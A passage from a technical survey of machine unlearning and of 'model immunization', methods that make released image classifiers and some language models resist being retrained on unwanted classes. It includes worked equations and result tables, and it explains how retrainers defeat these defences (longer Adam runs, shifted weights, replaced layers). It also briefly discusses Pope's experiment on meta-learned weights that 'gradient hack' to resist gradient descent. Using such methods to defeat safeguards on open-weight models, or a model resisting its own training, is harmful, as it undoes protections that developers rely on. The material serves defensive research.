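|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 60.8 |
| Reference model | 77.4 | 85.2 | 46.4 |
| Seven removal methods | 61.8 to 92.6 | 67.0 to 79.0 | 55.6 to 61.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the class was easier to recover than in the reference model after random labels and SalUn, but harder after NegGrad+ (67.1%) and SCRUB (74.8%), much as in the source-free audit. On CIFAR-100, it was harder to recover than in the reference model after all seven methods, and on TinyImageNet it was easier after all seven. The class was also easier to recover from the CIFAR-100 reference model than from the original network, which had trained on it. When only one class is removed, the choice of class and the training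 of the probe can evidently affect the result as much as the removal method does.

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the same correction as $\Delta RS$ by comparing the altered network's probe accuracy with the reference model's. Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without this correction. For example, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports 74.7% for Amnesiac, a removal method with zero ordinary accuracy on the unwanted class. Comparisons across papers are even harder to interpret. After SalUn on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured a probe accuracy of 92.6%, while *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports 16.4%.

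How much a recovery can reveal about what the features retain of a class depends on the labels used. A probe can learn a new boundary from thousands of labelled trucks. Five labelled pictures leave less room for this, and random vectors contain no information about trucks, so Dehghani and colleagues treat a source-free recovery as better evidence of structure in the features. Even so, the reference models' scores show that the audit needs the correction too.

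A test that withholds the removed class's label altogether can't show whether the features have changed. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) includes a test that retrains the head on wanted pictures only, with an expected accuracy of 0% on the removed class. This retraining lowers the head's bias for the removed class, which would produce that zero even if the features were untouched.

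*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* takes the opposite extreme and projects the unwanted class's directions out of the features. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to about 10%, which is chance. A network that had never seen the class would be expected to score much higher. The paper calls the destruction irreversible, which may be true if the retrainer keeps the features frozen, but a retrainer who also trains the layers below the head can build new features from labelled pictures, as any fresh network does.

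## Training the network against a simulated retraining

Most of the removal methods so far change the weights without checking how later training will affect them. To prevent relearning, an owner can add this check by copying the network, training the copy on the unwanted classes as a retrainer would, measuring how well it learned them, and adjusting the original weights so that the next copy learns them less well. Most prevention methods use some version of this procedure. Two early examples, a text classifier from 2022 and the image-classifier method SOPHON from 2024, did very well in their own tests, but SOPHON did badly in a later independent test.

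### The two loops

The procedure comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. MAML searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task give good results. Prevention searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on the unwanted classes give poor results.

Let $\theta$ be the weights the owner will release, $L_w$ the loss on the wanted classes and $L_u$ the loss on the unwanted ones. The inner loop starts from a copy of $\theta$ and takes $K$ training steps on the unwanted classes:

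$$\theta_0=\theta,\qquad \theta_k=\theta_{k-1}-\alpha\nabla L_u(\theta_{k-1})$$

The outer loop then changes $\theta$ itself to minimize

$$L_w(\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_u(\theta_k)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the owner will sacrifice on the wanted classes. The minus sign means that the outer loop prefers starting weights from which the copies still have a high loss on the unwanted classes after training. If the owner skips the inner loop, all that remains is to raise the loss on the unwanted classes at the current weights. Golatkar and colleagues had already found that a network treated this way relearns quickly.

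The outer loop needs the derivative of $L_u(\theta_k)$ with respect to $\theta$, which is harder to get than an ordinary gradient. Moving the starting point also changes every gradient that the copy meets along the way, so the chain rule brings in the curvature at each step:

$$\nabla_\theta L_u(\theta_k)=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{k-1})\,\nabla L_u(\theta_k)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_j$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_u$ at $\theta_j$. The terms containing $H_j$ are the second-order terms. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, each Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries. Software can multiply a vector by the Hessian without writing out the matrix, but it has to store or recompute the whole inner loop.

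The first-order shortcut replaces every bracket with the identity. The owner computes an ordinary gradient at the trained copy and applies it to the original weights, as if shifting the starting weights shifted the trained weights by the same amount.

### One inner and one outer step

A model with a single weight $w$ can illustrate both loops. Suppose the wanted loss is $\frac12(w-1)^2$ and the unwanted loss is $\frac12(w-3)^2$. The original weight is 1, where the wanted loss is zero. The inner learning rate is 0.5, the outer learning rate is 0.1, $\lambda$ is 1, and the simulated retrainer takes one step.

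1. The gradient of the unwanted loss at $w=1$ is $1-3=-2$, so the copy moves to $1-0.5\times(-2)=2$. Its unwanted loss falls from 2 to 0.5.
2. At the copy, the gradient is $2-3=-1$. The second derivative of the unwanted loss is 1 everywhere, so the bracket is $1-0.5\times1=0.5$, and the derivative with respect to the original weight is $0.5\times(-1)=-0.5$.
3. The wanted loss has zero gradient at $w=1$. The outer gradient is therefore $0-(-0.5)=0.5$, and the released weight moves to $1-0.1\times0.5=0.95$.

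A retrainer who starts from 0.95 reaches 1.975 after one step, with an unwanted loss of 0.525 instead of 0.5. The wanted loss has risen from 0 to about 0.001.

With the first-order shortcut, the derivative in the second step is −1 instead of −0.5, and the weight moves to 0.90. The direction is right but the step is twice as long, which in this model has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. The shortcut can also move the weight in the wrong direction. If the second derivative were 3, the bracket would be −0.5, and the shortcut would move the weight to where the retrainer does better.

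Repeating the full outer step brings the weight to 1/3, where the gain on one task balances the loss on the other. The retrainer's loss after one step is then 0.89, and the wanted loss is 0.22. However, this delays the retrainer very little. Each retraining step halves the distance to 3, wherever it starts, so the extra distance adds less than half a step. In a loss with the same curvature everywhere, the outer loop can only move the start further away. To make learning slow, it has to find places where the gradients are small or lead into a local optimum (a point that is better than its surroundings but still poor). A real network has enough weights that such places may exist for the unwanted classes but not for the wanted ones.

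### Profession without gender

Henderson and colleagues first described their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, in 2022 and published the conference version in 2023. They tested it on the biographies with neutral pronouns mentioned earlier, using BERT-tiny, a very small version of the language model BERT, which turns a text into a vector. The wanted task was predicting a person's profession, and the unwanted task was predicting their gender. Each text had both labels, so the network couldn't just stop responding to the inputs for the unwanted task.

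In their inner loop, the simulated retrainer has its own head and learning rate. The outer loop trains both to make the copy better at predicting gender, while it trains the released weights to make the copy worse at it. The owner therefore defends against a retrainer who improves during the intervention.

Henderson and colleagues also guard against label flipping. With only two labels, the easiest way to get a high loss is to confidently give every biography the wrong gender. Such a network has learned the task perfectly, and anyone can use it by swapping its answers. Before measuring the loss, they therefore fit a small linear map to the copy's two scores, chosen to make the loss as low as possible. If the network has only swapped the labels, the map swaps them back and the loss is low, so flipping labels doesn't help the outer loop raise it.

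The intervention ran for 50,000 outer steps. The researchers then tried to retrain the network with a limited number of labelled biographies. They made 50 attempts to find good settings for the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and which layers to freeze. They chose the best settings on the full evaluation set, which a real retrainer with few samples wouldn't have, and repeated the search six times with different samples.

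At every sample size tested, the treated network learned gender about as well as a network with random weights, and no better. The released weights therefore gave the retrainer no head start, which is complete success by the standard of a fresh network. The retrainer could still learn gender, since a fresh network also improves with more samples.

The baseline was plain adversarial censoring, an older method that trains a head to predict gender and changes the features to defeat that head, with no simulated retraining. After fine-tuning, it made no apparent difference at any sample size. The depth of the inner loop, meaning the number of simulated retraining steps, mattered a great deal. Sixteen steps were enough to bring the retrainer down to nearly the level of random weights, even though the real retraining ran for up to 1,000. The correction for flipped labels helped only modestly.

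The network also still classified professions well. After fine-tuning on a few samples, it did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, but Henderson and colleagues point out that it had an advantage because the intervention had already trained it on professions.

They defined two measures of how hard relearning is, the computation needed and the data needed, but used only the second. They therefore don't report how long relearning takes when the retrainer has plenty of labelled biographies. The retrainer also learned the same task from the same collection of texts that the intervention used, so the experiment doesn't show whether the resistance would extend to a related task. They list both questions as future work.

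### SOPHON's alternating loops

Deng and colleagues applied the two-level scheme to image classifiers. They first trained networks on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. They then tried to stop the networks from learning a second dataset, such as CIFAR-10, treating all of its classes as unwanted.

SOPHON alternates between two loops. The fine-tuning suppression loop simulates retraining for 50 steps with the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. For each simulation, the loop draws a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01 and a batch size between 50 and 250, and either keeps the whole network or replaces the last layer with random weights. It measures the loss on separate unwanted pictures after every step, adds up these losses, and updates the released weights with the first-order shortcut. The other loop takes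 an ordinary training step on ImageNette to repair the damage.

By default, the two loops alternate 800 times, with three simulations each time, one per graphics card. That makes 120,000 simulated training steps, 24 times the 5,000 that the retrainer took in the main tests.

### Why raising the loss is unstable

The suppression loop can't simply raise the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives the true class a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has size $1-p$. Ordinary training raises $p$, so the gradient shrinks and the weights settle. When the owner raises the loss instead, $p$ falls and the gradient grows towards 1, which pushes hardest on the pictures that the network already gets most wrong. The loss also has no upper limit, so it can be raised indefinitely. When Deng and colleagues tried this, some runs jumped abruptly and others ended in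 NaN (not-a-number) values.

Inverse cross-entropy is one of two proposed replacements for raising the ordinary loss. It minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. The gradient on that class's score is $p$, so it is large while the network is right and close to zero once it is confidently wrong. At $p=0.9$, the gradient is 0.9, compared with 0.1 from raising the ordinary loss. At $p=0.01$, it is 0.01, compared with 0.99.

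The alternative trains the network towards equal probabilities for all $C$ classes by minimizing

$$-\frac1C\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\,p_j)$$

The gradient for each score is $p_j-1/C$, which is zero when the probabilities are equal. In more than 200 runs with the two replacements, Deng and colleagues saw no instability.

Inverse cross-entropy uses labels and works against one labelling of the pictures, so an owner could block recognition of race in photographs of faces while keeping recognition of gender. Equal probabilities work against any classification of those pictures and don't need labels themselves, but the simulated retrainer still needs labels to train on.

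Inverse cross-entropy also has a weakness. Its loss is lowest when the network never gives the right label, and a network can avoid the right label reliably only if it can identify it. When Deng and colleagues retrained SOPHON networks with various learning rates and batch sizes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was often near 1% in the first epochs. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10%, so 1% suggests that the networks could still distinguish the classes to some degree, much like the flipped labels in the gender experiment. SOPHON has no step that corrects for this.

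### Accuracy against a fresh network

The next table shows the percent accuracy on the unwanted dataset after 20 epochs of retraining. The main network is CAFormer, which has about 54 million weights. Before the intervention, accuracy on ImageNette was 99.6% for CAFormer, 98.6% for ResNet-18 and 95.4% for VGG, an older convolutional design.

| Network | Unwanted dataset | ImageNette, after SOPHON | Fresh network | Original, retrained | SOPHON, retrained |
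|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 |
| CAFormer | CINIC-10 (extended CIFAR-10) | 97.6 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 |
| CAFormer | STL-10 (similar objects) | 97.4 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 |
| CAFormer | MNIST | 97.6 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 |
| CAFormer | SVHN | 97.8 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 18.0 |

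The treated networks end up far less accurate than the fresh ones, so under these conditions a retrainer would do better to start with a fresh network. The simulated retraining seems to be responsible. Deng and colleagues also tested non-transferable learning, an earlier method that aims for low accuracy on an unwanted dataset but doesn't simulate retraining. Its network scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 before retraining, close to the original network's 9.3%. Twenty epochs of retraining raised this to 84.4%, almost exactly what the original network reached.

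The original ResNet-18 finished slightly below the fresh one, so training on ImageNette had given the retrainer no lasting advantage on CIFAR-10 for the defense to remove. The fresh networks are also weak baselines, since Jordan's much smaller network, with a better training recipe, reached 94% on CIFAR-10 from scratch in seconds.

SOPHON seems to have made the features of unwanted pictures so similar that a new last layer can barely tell the classes apart. Accuracy on SVHN was 19.6% at every measurement from the first epoch to the twentieth, with no variation between repeats, and on MNIST it stayed at 11.3% until at least the fifteenth. Those are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the networks were apparently labelling every picture as a 1. On CIFAR-10, training only a new last layer gave at most 10.4% accuracy, compared with 44.5% with the original features.

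It is also unclear whether the retrainer used only new pictures. Deng and colleagues say that they split each unwanted training set in half, one for the intervention and one for the retrainer. But they count 250 steps of 200 pictures per epoch, which adds up to all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Either an epoch here means two passes through the retrainer's half, or the retrainer had pictures that the intervention had already used.

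### Retraining for longer

The main results use the Momentum optimiser, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale them for each weight. The results differ with optimisers that do rescale them. The table gives CAFormer's CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Optimiser | Fresh network, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 10.6 | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 10.4 | – |
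| Adagrad | 64.2 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

The retrainer ended 12 points above the fresh network with Adam and 14 points above it with Adadelta. The fresh network trained for fewer epochs, but with Adam it had already reached 62.7% after five epochs and hardly improved afterwards. The Adagrad figure is an average over repeats that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs probably escaped and others didn't.

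Adam eventually overcame SOPHON's defence, although SOPHON simulates only Adam and one would expect a defence to be strongest against the optimiser it trained on. The length of the simulation may explain this. It covers 50 steps, a fifth of an epoch, while the retraining ran for 50 epochs, or 12,500 steps. The defence did last much longer than the simulation, as accuracy under Adam was still 10.0% after 2,500 steps and rose only later. The results would also fit a defence that leaves the network in a flat region of the loss. Gradients there are tiny, so Momentum hardly moves, while Adam divides by the size of the gradient and keeps moving at close to its normal speed.

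SOPHON therefore achieved weak resistance (a delay) rather than strong resistance. Deng and colleagues estimate that the treated network took 40 to 50 epochs to match and then pass the fresh network, compared with three or four epochs from scratch, and call this ten times the effort. Whether the delay would discourage retrainers depends on the accuracy they want. Under Henderson and colleagues' cost formula, the treated network is worthless to a retrainer who needs 60% accuracy, because a fresh network gets there sooner. The treated network is still useful to one who needs 75%, which the fresh network never reached in this experiment. What the treated network had learned from ImageNette still helped after the slow start.

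### An independent test of SOPHON

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) tested SOPHON and four other methods on a VGG-13 network. The wanted pictures came from CIFAR-10 and the unwanted ones from STL-10, or the reverse, and both sets used the same labels. The retrainer had a tenth of the training set and up to 50 epochs. The table shows SOPHON's average accuracies in percent.

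| Retraining | Wanted pictures | Unwanted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 24.8 |
| Labelled unwanted pictures, last layer only | 70.5 | 24.5 |
| Labelled unwanted pictures, all layers | 68.0 | 72.9 |
| Unlabelled unwanted pictures (SHOT, the best of six methods) | 64.8 | 56.7 |
| Wanted pictures, all layers | 83.4 | 32.2 |
| Wanted pictures with distortions (TransNTL) | 83.8 | 60.1 |

An ordinary network scored 88.2% on the wanted pictures and 65.7% on the unwanted ones. SOPHON thus lowered accuracy on the wanted pictures by almost 19 points, and retraining all the layers then raised accuracy on the unwanted ones above the ordinary network's. Accuracy on the unwanted pictures recovered better with SOPHON than with any of the other four methods, although SOPHON was the only one of the five designed to resist retraining. Two of the others resisted relearning better, but only because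 retraining ruined their networks and left them poor at both datasets.

The retrainer didn't need labels for the unwanted pictures, and TransNTL didn't use those pictures at all. It trains the network to make the same predictions for distorted wanted pictures as for the originals, which removes some of the network's sensitivity to a picture's style.

This is a harder test than blocking separate classes, because airplanes look similar in both datasets and the network must recognise them in only one. The recoveries without labels probably depend on this similarity, since the network had kept a working label for airplanes. Hong and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy before retraining, which may have favoured settings with little resistance. So the 72.9% doesn't show that SOPHON would fail as badly on the original tasks. SOPHON's own long runs with Adam are better evidence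 for those.

Language-model researchers tried both methods too. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) adapted the censoring method and found that training to raise the cross-entropy loss diverged under a range of settings, as it had for image classifiers. With a cap on the loss, training no longer diverged, but the model kept too little of its harmless ability and resisted retraining on some subjects better than on others. The same paper proposed TAR, which keeps the two loops but trains for good behaviour in the retrained copy instead of a high loss. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites a finding that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged fluency and unrelated abilities. TAR is still used for comparison, and is one of the seven defences that *TamperBench* (2026) provides for testing.

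### What the owner has to have and to guess

Both methods need many labelled samples of the unwanted classes, some to train the simulated retrainer and others to measure how well it learned. For CIFAR-10, half the training set is 25,000 labelled pictures. The owner also needs samples of the wanted classes throughout, because without them nothing would stop the outer loop from ruining the whole network. Neither paper reports what happens to an unwanted class that the intervention never used.

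The owner must also guess how the retrainer will train. Henderson and colleagues let the simulated retrainer learn its own learning rate, and Deng and colleagues draw learning rates at random from a wide range, so that the defence doesn't depend on a single value. Those guesses carried over fairly well to Momentum and Nesterov, two optimizers that SOPHON never simulated. The guess about duration did worse, and it is the hardest to improve, because every extra simulated step adds computation to every outer step, while the retrainer has to do a long run only once. Later methods have the same problem in other forms. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) tests several of them against retrainers whose settings differ from those the owner assumed, and concludes that they don't protect reliably.

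## A CIFAR-10 test with five wanted and five unwanted classes

SOPHON needs about 120,000 simulated training steps, and training with Adam for long enough still defeats it. An owner might avoid the simulation by releasing weights at which the unwanted pictures produce no useful gradient. In 2023, students in a deep-learning course at MIT tried this on CIFAR-10 for a course project. The project wasn't peer reviewed, so its numbers call for some caution, but the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand.

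### The split and the retraining

The students treated classes 0 to 4 (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) as wanted and classes 5 to 9 (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unwanted. They divided the 60,000 pictures into 40,000 for the intervention, 10,000 for retraining and 10,000 for testing. If each part had equal numbers of every class, the retrainer had about 1,000 pictures of each unwanted class.

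To retrain a network, they replaced its last layer with a new one, froze the other layers, and trained the new layer on pictures from the unwanted classes. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 and averaged the results over five random seeds. Random guessing among the five unwanted classes gives 20% accuracy.

They compared three interventions: a popular unlearning method as a baseline; reversed MAML, a version of the two-level objective from the previous section; and their own method, selective knowledge distillation.

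### Selective knowledge distillation

The method depends on the ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The owner first trains an ordinary network, the teacher, to recognise the wanted classes. The owner then trains a student network with the same design, but without the last ReLU and the last layer. The student learns to output the teacher's second-to-last-layer activations for each wanted picture, and a vector with every entry equal to −100 for each unwanted one. Finally, the owner puts the ReLU back, adds a last layer, and trains only that layer on the wanted pictures.

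Suppose the second-to-last layer has three units:

| Picture | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (wanted) | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0.5) |
| Truck (unwanted) | (−98, −103, −100) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Ship (unwanted) | (−101, −97, −99) | (0, 0, 0) |

A retrainer now adds a new last layer with one row for each of the five unwanted classes. As in any linear layer, each weight's gradient is the error at its output multiplied by its input. If the new layer starts by giving each class a probability of 0.2, the truck picture's gradient for the truck row is $(0.2-1)\times 0=0$ for all three weights. The biases still have a gradient, −0.8 for trucks, but a bias adds the same amount to its class's score for every picture, so the new layer can only learn to label every picture a truck.

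The layers below the ReLU get no gradient from these pictures either, because the ReLU's output doesn't change when a strongly negative input moves slightly. So unfreezing them would not help a retrainer who uses only pictures like these. Adam can enlarge a tiny gradient, which may be how it overcame SOPHON, but it can't enlarge a gradient of exactly zero.

### Why accuracy reached 40%

Accuracy on the unwanted classes never rose above about 40% during retraining. That maximum is low but still twice chance, so the network must have passed on some information.

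The shortfall comes from unwanted pictures that leave at least one unit positive, which the students call misses and found to be generally rare. But pictures that arrive as all zeros all get the same label, which can be right for only one of the five unwanted classes, or at most 20% of the unwanted test pictures. At 40% accuracy, the other 20 points must come from misses, so at least a fifth of the unwanted test pictures were misses. Perhaps misses were rare among the pictures used to train the student network and more common among new ones.

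The mechanism also depends on having several unwanted classes. If trucks were the only unwanted class, every truck but few other pictures would arrive as zeros, so the zeros would identify trucks. A retrainer could add a truck row with three weights of −1 and a bias of 1. In the example, this row would give the truck a score of 1 and the cat a score of −1.5. Selective knowledge distillation makes unwanted pictures very easy to recognise as a group, even though it hides the differences between their classes.

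### The other two methods

Reversed MAML also takes the wanted classes through a simulated retraining. With one inner step, it amounts to minimizing

$$L_w\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_w(\theta)\big)-L_u\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_u(\theta)\big)$$

The released weights should adapt well to the wanted classes and badly to the unwanted ones. Both new methods kept higher accuracy on the wanted classes than the unlearning baseline. After each of the three interventions, the retrained last layer could still learn the unwanted classes to some extent. The students singled out only selective knowledge distillation for keeping accuracy on those classes near 40%.

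The baseline's weakness is unsurprising because the test discards the last layer, where many unlearning methods have most of their effect. Gao and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which each class's average features are fixed and the owner raises the loss on unwanted class $k$. At first, that class's row in the last layer's weight matrix points along its average feature vector $\mu_k$. Raising the loss changes the row to $-(1-\gamma)\mu_k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so it points the opposite way. Replacing the last layer removes this change completely.

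The 40% would be easier to interpret if the MIT project had also reported results for two baselines. The first is the same last layer trained on a reference model's features. The second is a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels, which does better than chance on CIFAR-10 without any network. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) includes the second comparison in its definition of a protected model, whose features must be harder to learn from than the raw input.

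The retrainer could also use a more powerful head. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024) tests EncoderLock, another defence for frozen features, against new heads of various depths and widths. It also gives the retrainer the whole unwanted dataset instead of a tenth of it, and reports strong resistance. A deeper head can't separate pictures that all arrive as zeros, but it might learn more from the unwanted pictures that don't.

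The students say that their experiments were small and that an owner often can't list every unwanted task in advance. Their method needs labels showing which examples are unwanted, but not the individual class labels. They didn't test it on an unwanted class held out of the intervention. Held-out trucks might well produce positive values because they resemble cars, which are a wanted class. Henderson and colleagues had published a method for resisting retraining a year earlier, though the students believed that nobody had studied the problem before.

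### The same zeros by accident

Pope (2021) had already come across this mechanism, without designing it, in the forum post *Meta learning to gradient hack*. He wanted to know whether a network's weights can resist gradient descent. His outer loop searched for starting weights from which a small four-layer network would output 1 for every input $x$, even after 70 to 120 steps of simulated retraining on $\sin(x)$.

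After 100,000 outer steps, the network's output stayed flat during retraining. Pope then tried 10,000 retraining steps with a learning rate 10,000 times higher, a penalty on large weights, and an optimiser that changes weights by relative amounts. The network did not learn the sine curve with any of them. He inspected the activations and found that all inputs to the last layer's ReLU were negative for every $x$.

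Retraining could still change the last bias. In 70 steps, the network's output fell from about 1.68 to about 1. With the loss Pope used, the gradient for the bias is 1 whenever the output is above the whole sine curve, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the bias should fall by 0.7 in 70 steps, which matches the observed drop. The outer loop had set the bias to a starting value that would be right at the end of the simulated retraining. With more steps, the output would continue to fall.

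A commenter on the post, leogao, had predicted that the method could only protect a constant function, since a ReLU that outputs zero protects the weights below it but also passes on no information. Selective knowledge distillation partly avoids this because the zeros appear only for unwanted pictures. But training on wanted pictures can still change the same weights, so a retrainer who mixes in some cats and airplanes may make some units positive for trucks again. The MIT test excludes this possibility by freezing the layers.

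### Making gradients collide

A method can also keep the gradients but make them less useful. *Disposable Transfer Learning for Selective Source Task Unlearning* (Koh, Shon and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that trains a network on a large private dataset, adapts it to a small task, and publishes the result. The company wants the published network to do the small task without letting others benefit from the private data.

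Let $g_m$ and $g_n$ be the gradients of the loss for two private pictures. A training step on picture $m$ changes the loss on picture $n$ by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_n\approx-\eta\,g_m^\top g_n$$

If the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, 2), their inner product is 8, and a step on one picture with a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the loss on the other by 0.08. If the second gradient were (−1, 3), the inner product would be zero and the step would not reduce the other picture's loss. The owner minimizes the gradient collision loss, which is the average inner product over pairs of pictures. In practice, Koh and colleagues split each batch of private pictures into four groups and use the average gradient of each group. A second loss term keeps the network's outputs on the small task close to what they were.

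Their test, piggyback accuracy, measures the accuracy a model reaches after a fixed retraining procedure, whereas relearn time measures how much training it needs to reach a fixed accuracy. Retraining can change every layer. The next table gives the ResNet-18 results with CIFAR-100 as the unwanted dataset and CIFAR-10, using only 1% of its training pictures, as the wanted task. The last three columns give accuracy after retraining on 10% of CIFAR-100, 10% of STL-10 and 1% of SVHN. The absolute figures come from the supplement to *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning* (2023).

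| Network | CIFAR-100, before retraining | CIFAR-10 (wanted) | CIFAR-100, retrained | STL-10, retrained | SVHN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 1.0 | 8.5 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 22.4 |
| Trained only on the wanted task | 1.2 | 35.1 | 27.7 | 41.9 | 31.3 |
| Original | 67.5 | 70.9 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Random labels | 1.6 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 62.3 | 66.0 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.7 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 64.1 | 69.6 |
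| Raised loss | 0.0 | 71.2 | 60.9 | 65.2 | 71.1 |
| Gradient collision | 2.4 | 69.0 | 43.6 | 57.8 | 55.9 |

Equal probabilities and gradient collision gave almost the same CIFAR-100 accuracy before retraining, but their accuracies differed by 11.5 points afterwards. Koh and colleagues conclude that accuracy before retraining is a poor measure of what the network has lost. The linear probes also suggest this.

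Gradient collision removed 58% of the original network's advantage over a fresh one on CIFAR-100. On STL-10 and SVHN, which the intervention never used, it removed 29% and 15%. Some resistance therefore carried over to new tasks, but a retrainer would still gain a good deal from the released weights. This broad effect suits a company that wants to block every task except its own, but it is a drawback for an owner who wants harmless new tasks to stay easy to learn.

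Gradient collision also had almost no advantage over simpler methods in another experiment, which used TinyImageNet as the unwanted dataset. After retraining on 6% of it, the network reached 26.4% accuracy with gradient collision and 27.2% when the owner had simply raised the loss. The differences between all the networks shrink with more retraining pictures, so the method mostly hinders retrainers who have little data.

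### Minimizing the length of the gradient

In a short forum post, *An idea for removing knowledge from models*, Thomas Kwa suggests minimizing the length of the gradient so that a retrainer has nothing useful to follow. He reports no experiment. He also proposes a variant that minimizes the slope of the loss along the current gradient direction, while holding that direction fixed. If $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the derivative of both $\frac12\lVert g\rVert^2$ and the variant is $Hg$, so both versions move the weights in the same direction.

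Gradient collision turns out to be nearly the same idea. For $N$ pictures with average gradient $\bar g$, the average inner product over all pairs is

$$\frac{N\lVert\bar g\rVert^2-\frac1N\sum_n\lVert g_n\rVert^2}{N-1}$$

When $N$ is large, this is close to $\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$, the squared length of the average gradient, unless that length is already tiny. Koh and colleagues' results are therefore also some evidence about Kwa's suggestion. They tried a version that ignores the gradients' lengths and changes only the angles between them. It did worse than all the simpler methods, so shortening the gradients seems to matter.

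A short gradient can also mean that the network has already learned the task. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the unwanted loss is $\frac12(w-3)^2$ and its gradient is $w-3$. The gradient is zero only at $w=3$, where the unwanted loss is lowest, so minimizing the gradient's length would teach the network the unwanted task. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy before retraining fell to 2.4%, so gradient collision evidently did not lead to such a minimum. To block learning, the owner needs weights where the gradient is small and the loss is high. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses such flat regions, or plateaus, to protect language models.

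### Changing the layer or the starting point

A gradient is computed at a particular set of weights, and a retrainer can start from different ones. If the loss has curvature $c$ along some direction, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ in that direction changes the gradient by about $c\delta$. With a curvature of 100, a move of 0.01 is enough to restore a gradient of 1. When Koh and colleagues applied gradient collision to the dataset the network was supposed to keep learning, the total curvature rose from 66 to as much as 314. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, while test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.1%. If curvature rises similarly when the dataset is unwanted, adding a little random noise to the weights might restore much of the missing gradient.

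Selective knowledge distillation leaves the units' values before the ReLU far below zero, so their outputs can stay at zero after small changes, but not after a deliberate edit. In the earlier example, adding 100 to the three biases changes the truck's values after the ReLU from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0), and the ship's to (0, 3, 1). The remaining differences between the two images may be mostly noise, because the student network learned to output the same vector for both.

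The layer below may still distinguish the unwanted classes better. Suppose it represents a truck as (5, 0) and a ship as (0, 5), and a unit in the next layer has weights of −20 for both entries. Both pictures then give −100, as the owner intended. But a retrainer who discards the next layer and uses the weights (1, −1) instead gets 5 for the truck and −5 for the ship. The students acknowledge that their guarantee covers only one layer's activations and suggest extending it to all layers.

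The blocking can't extend to every layer, however. The first layer of a convolutional network responds to small patches of the picture, and a patch of blue sky looks the same above a ship as behind an airplane, so the layer can't output zeros for one and useful values for the other. Some early layers must pass on information about unwanted pictures, and a retrainer can keep those layers and replace the rest. The earlier the blocking begins, the fewer useful layers the retrainer can keep, and the closer retraining comes to training a fresh network.

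None of these three studies tests a retrainer who restarts from a chosen layer or from shifted weights. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tests four other methods against changes to the initialization, the data, and the way of retraining. In many cases, the protected model relearned the unwanted ability nearly as well as an unprotected one after such changes.

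## Obstructing restricted classes, and testing on held-out ones

A retrainer with only a few labelled pictures depends heavily on the released network's features. In *Learning to Obstruct*, Zheng and colleagues try to make those features fail for chosen classes while keeping them useful for all the others. Their method works fairly well against retrainers with five pictures per class, and less well against those with twenty. They tested only unwanted classes that they had used in the intervention, so their results don't show whether the network would also resist relearning a class the owner had no pictures of.

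### Learning a class from a few pictures

In few-shot classification, a program must recognise classes from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers describe a task by its number of classes and the number of labelled pictures in each. In a five-way one-shot task, the program might get one picture each of a bear, a dress, a lake, a bird and a lamp, and then sort new pictures into those five classes. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

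This is possible only because the program starts from a backbone, a feature extractor that someone has already trained on a large collection of pictures. ProtoNet, a simple few-shot learner, averages the feature vectors of the labelled pictures in class $k$ into a prototype $r_k$. It then gives a new picture $x$ the probability

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{-d(\phi(x),\,r_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(\phi(x),\,r_j)}}$$

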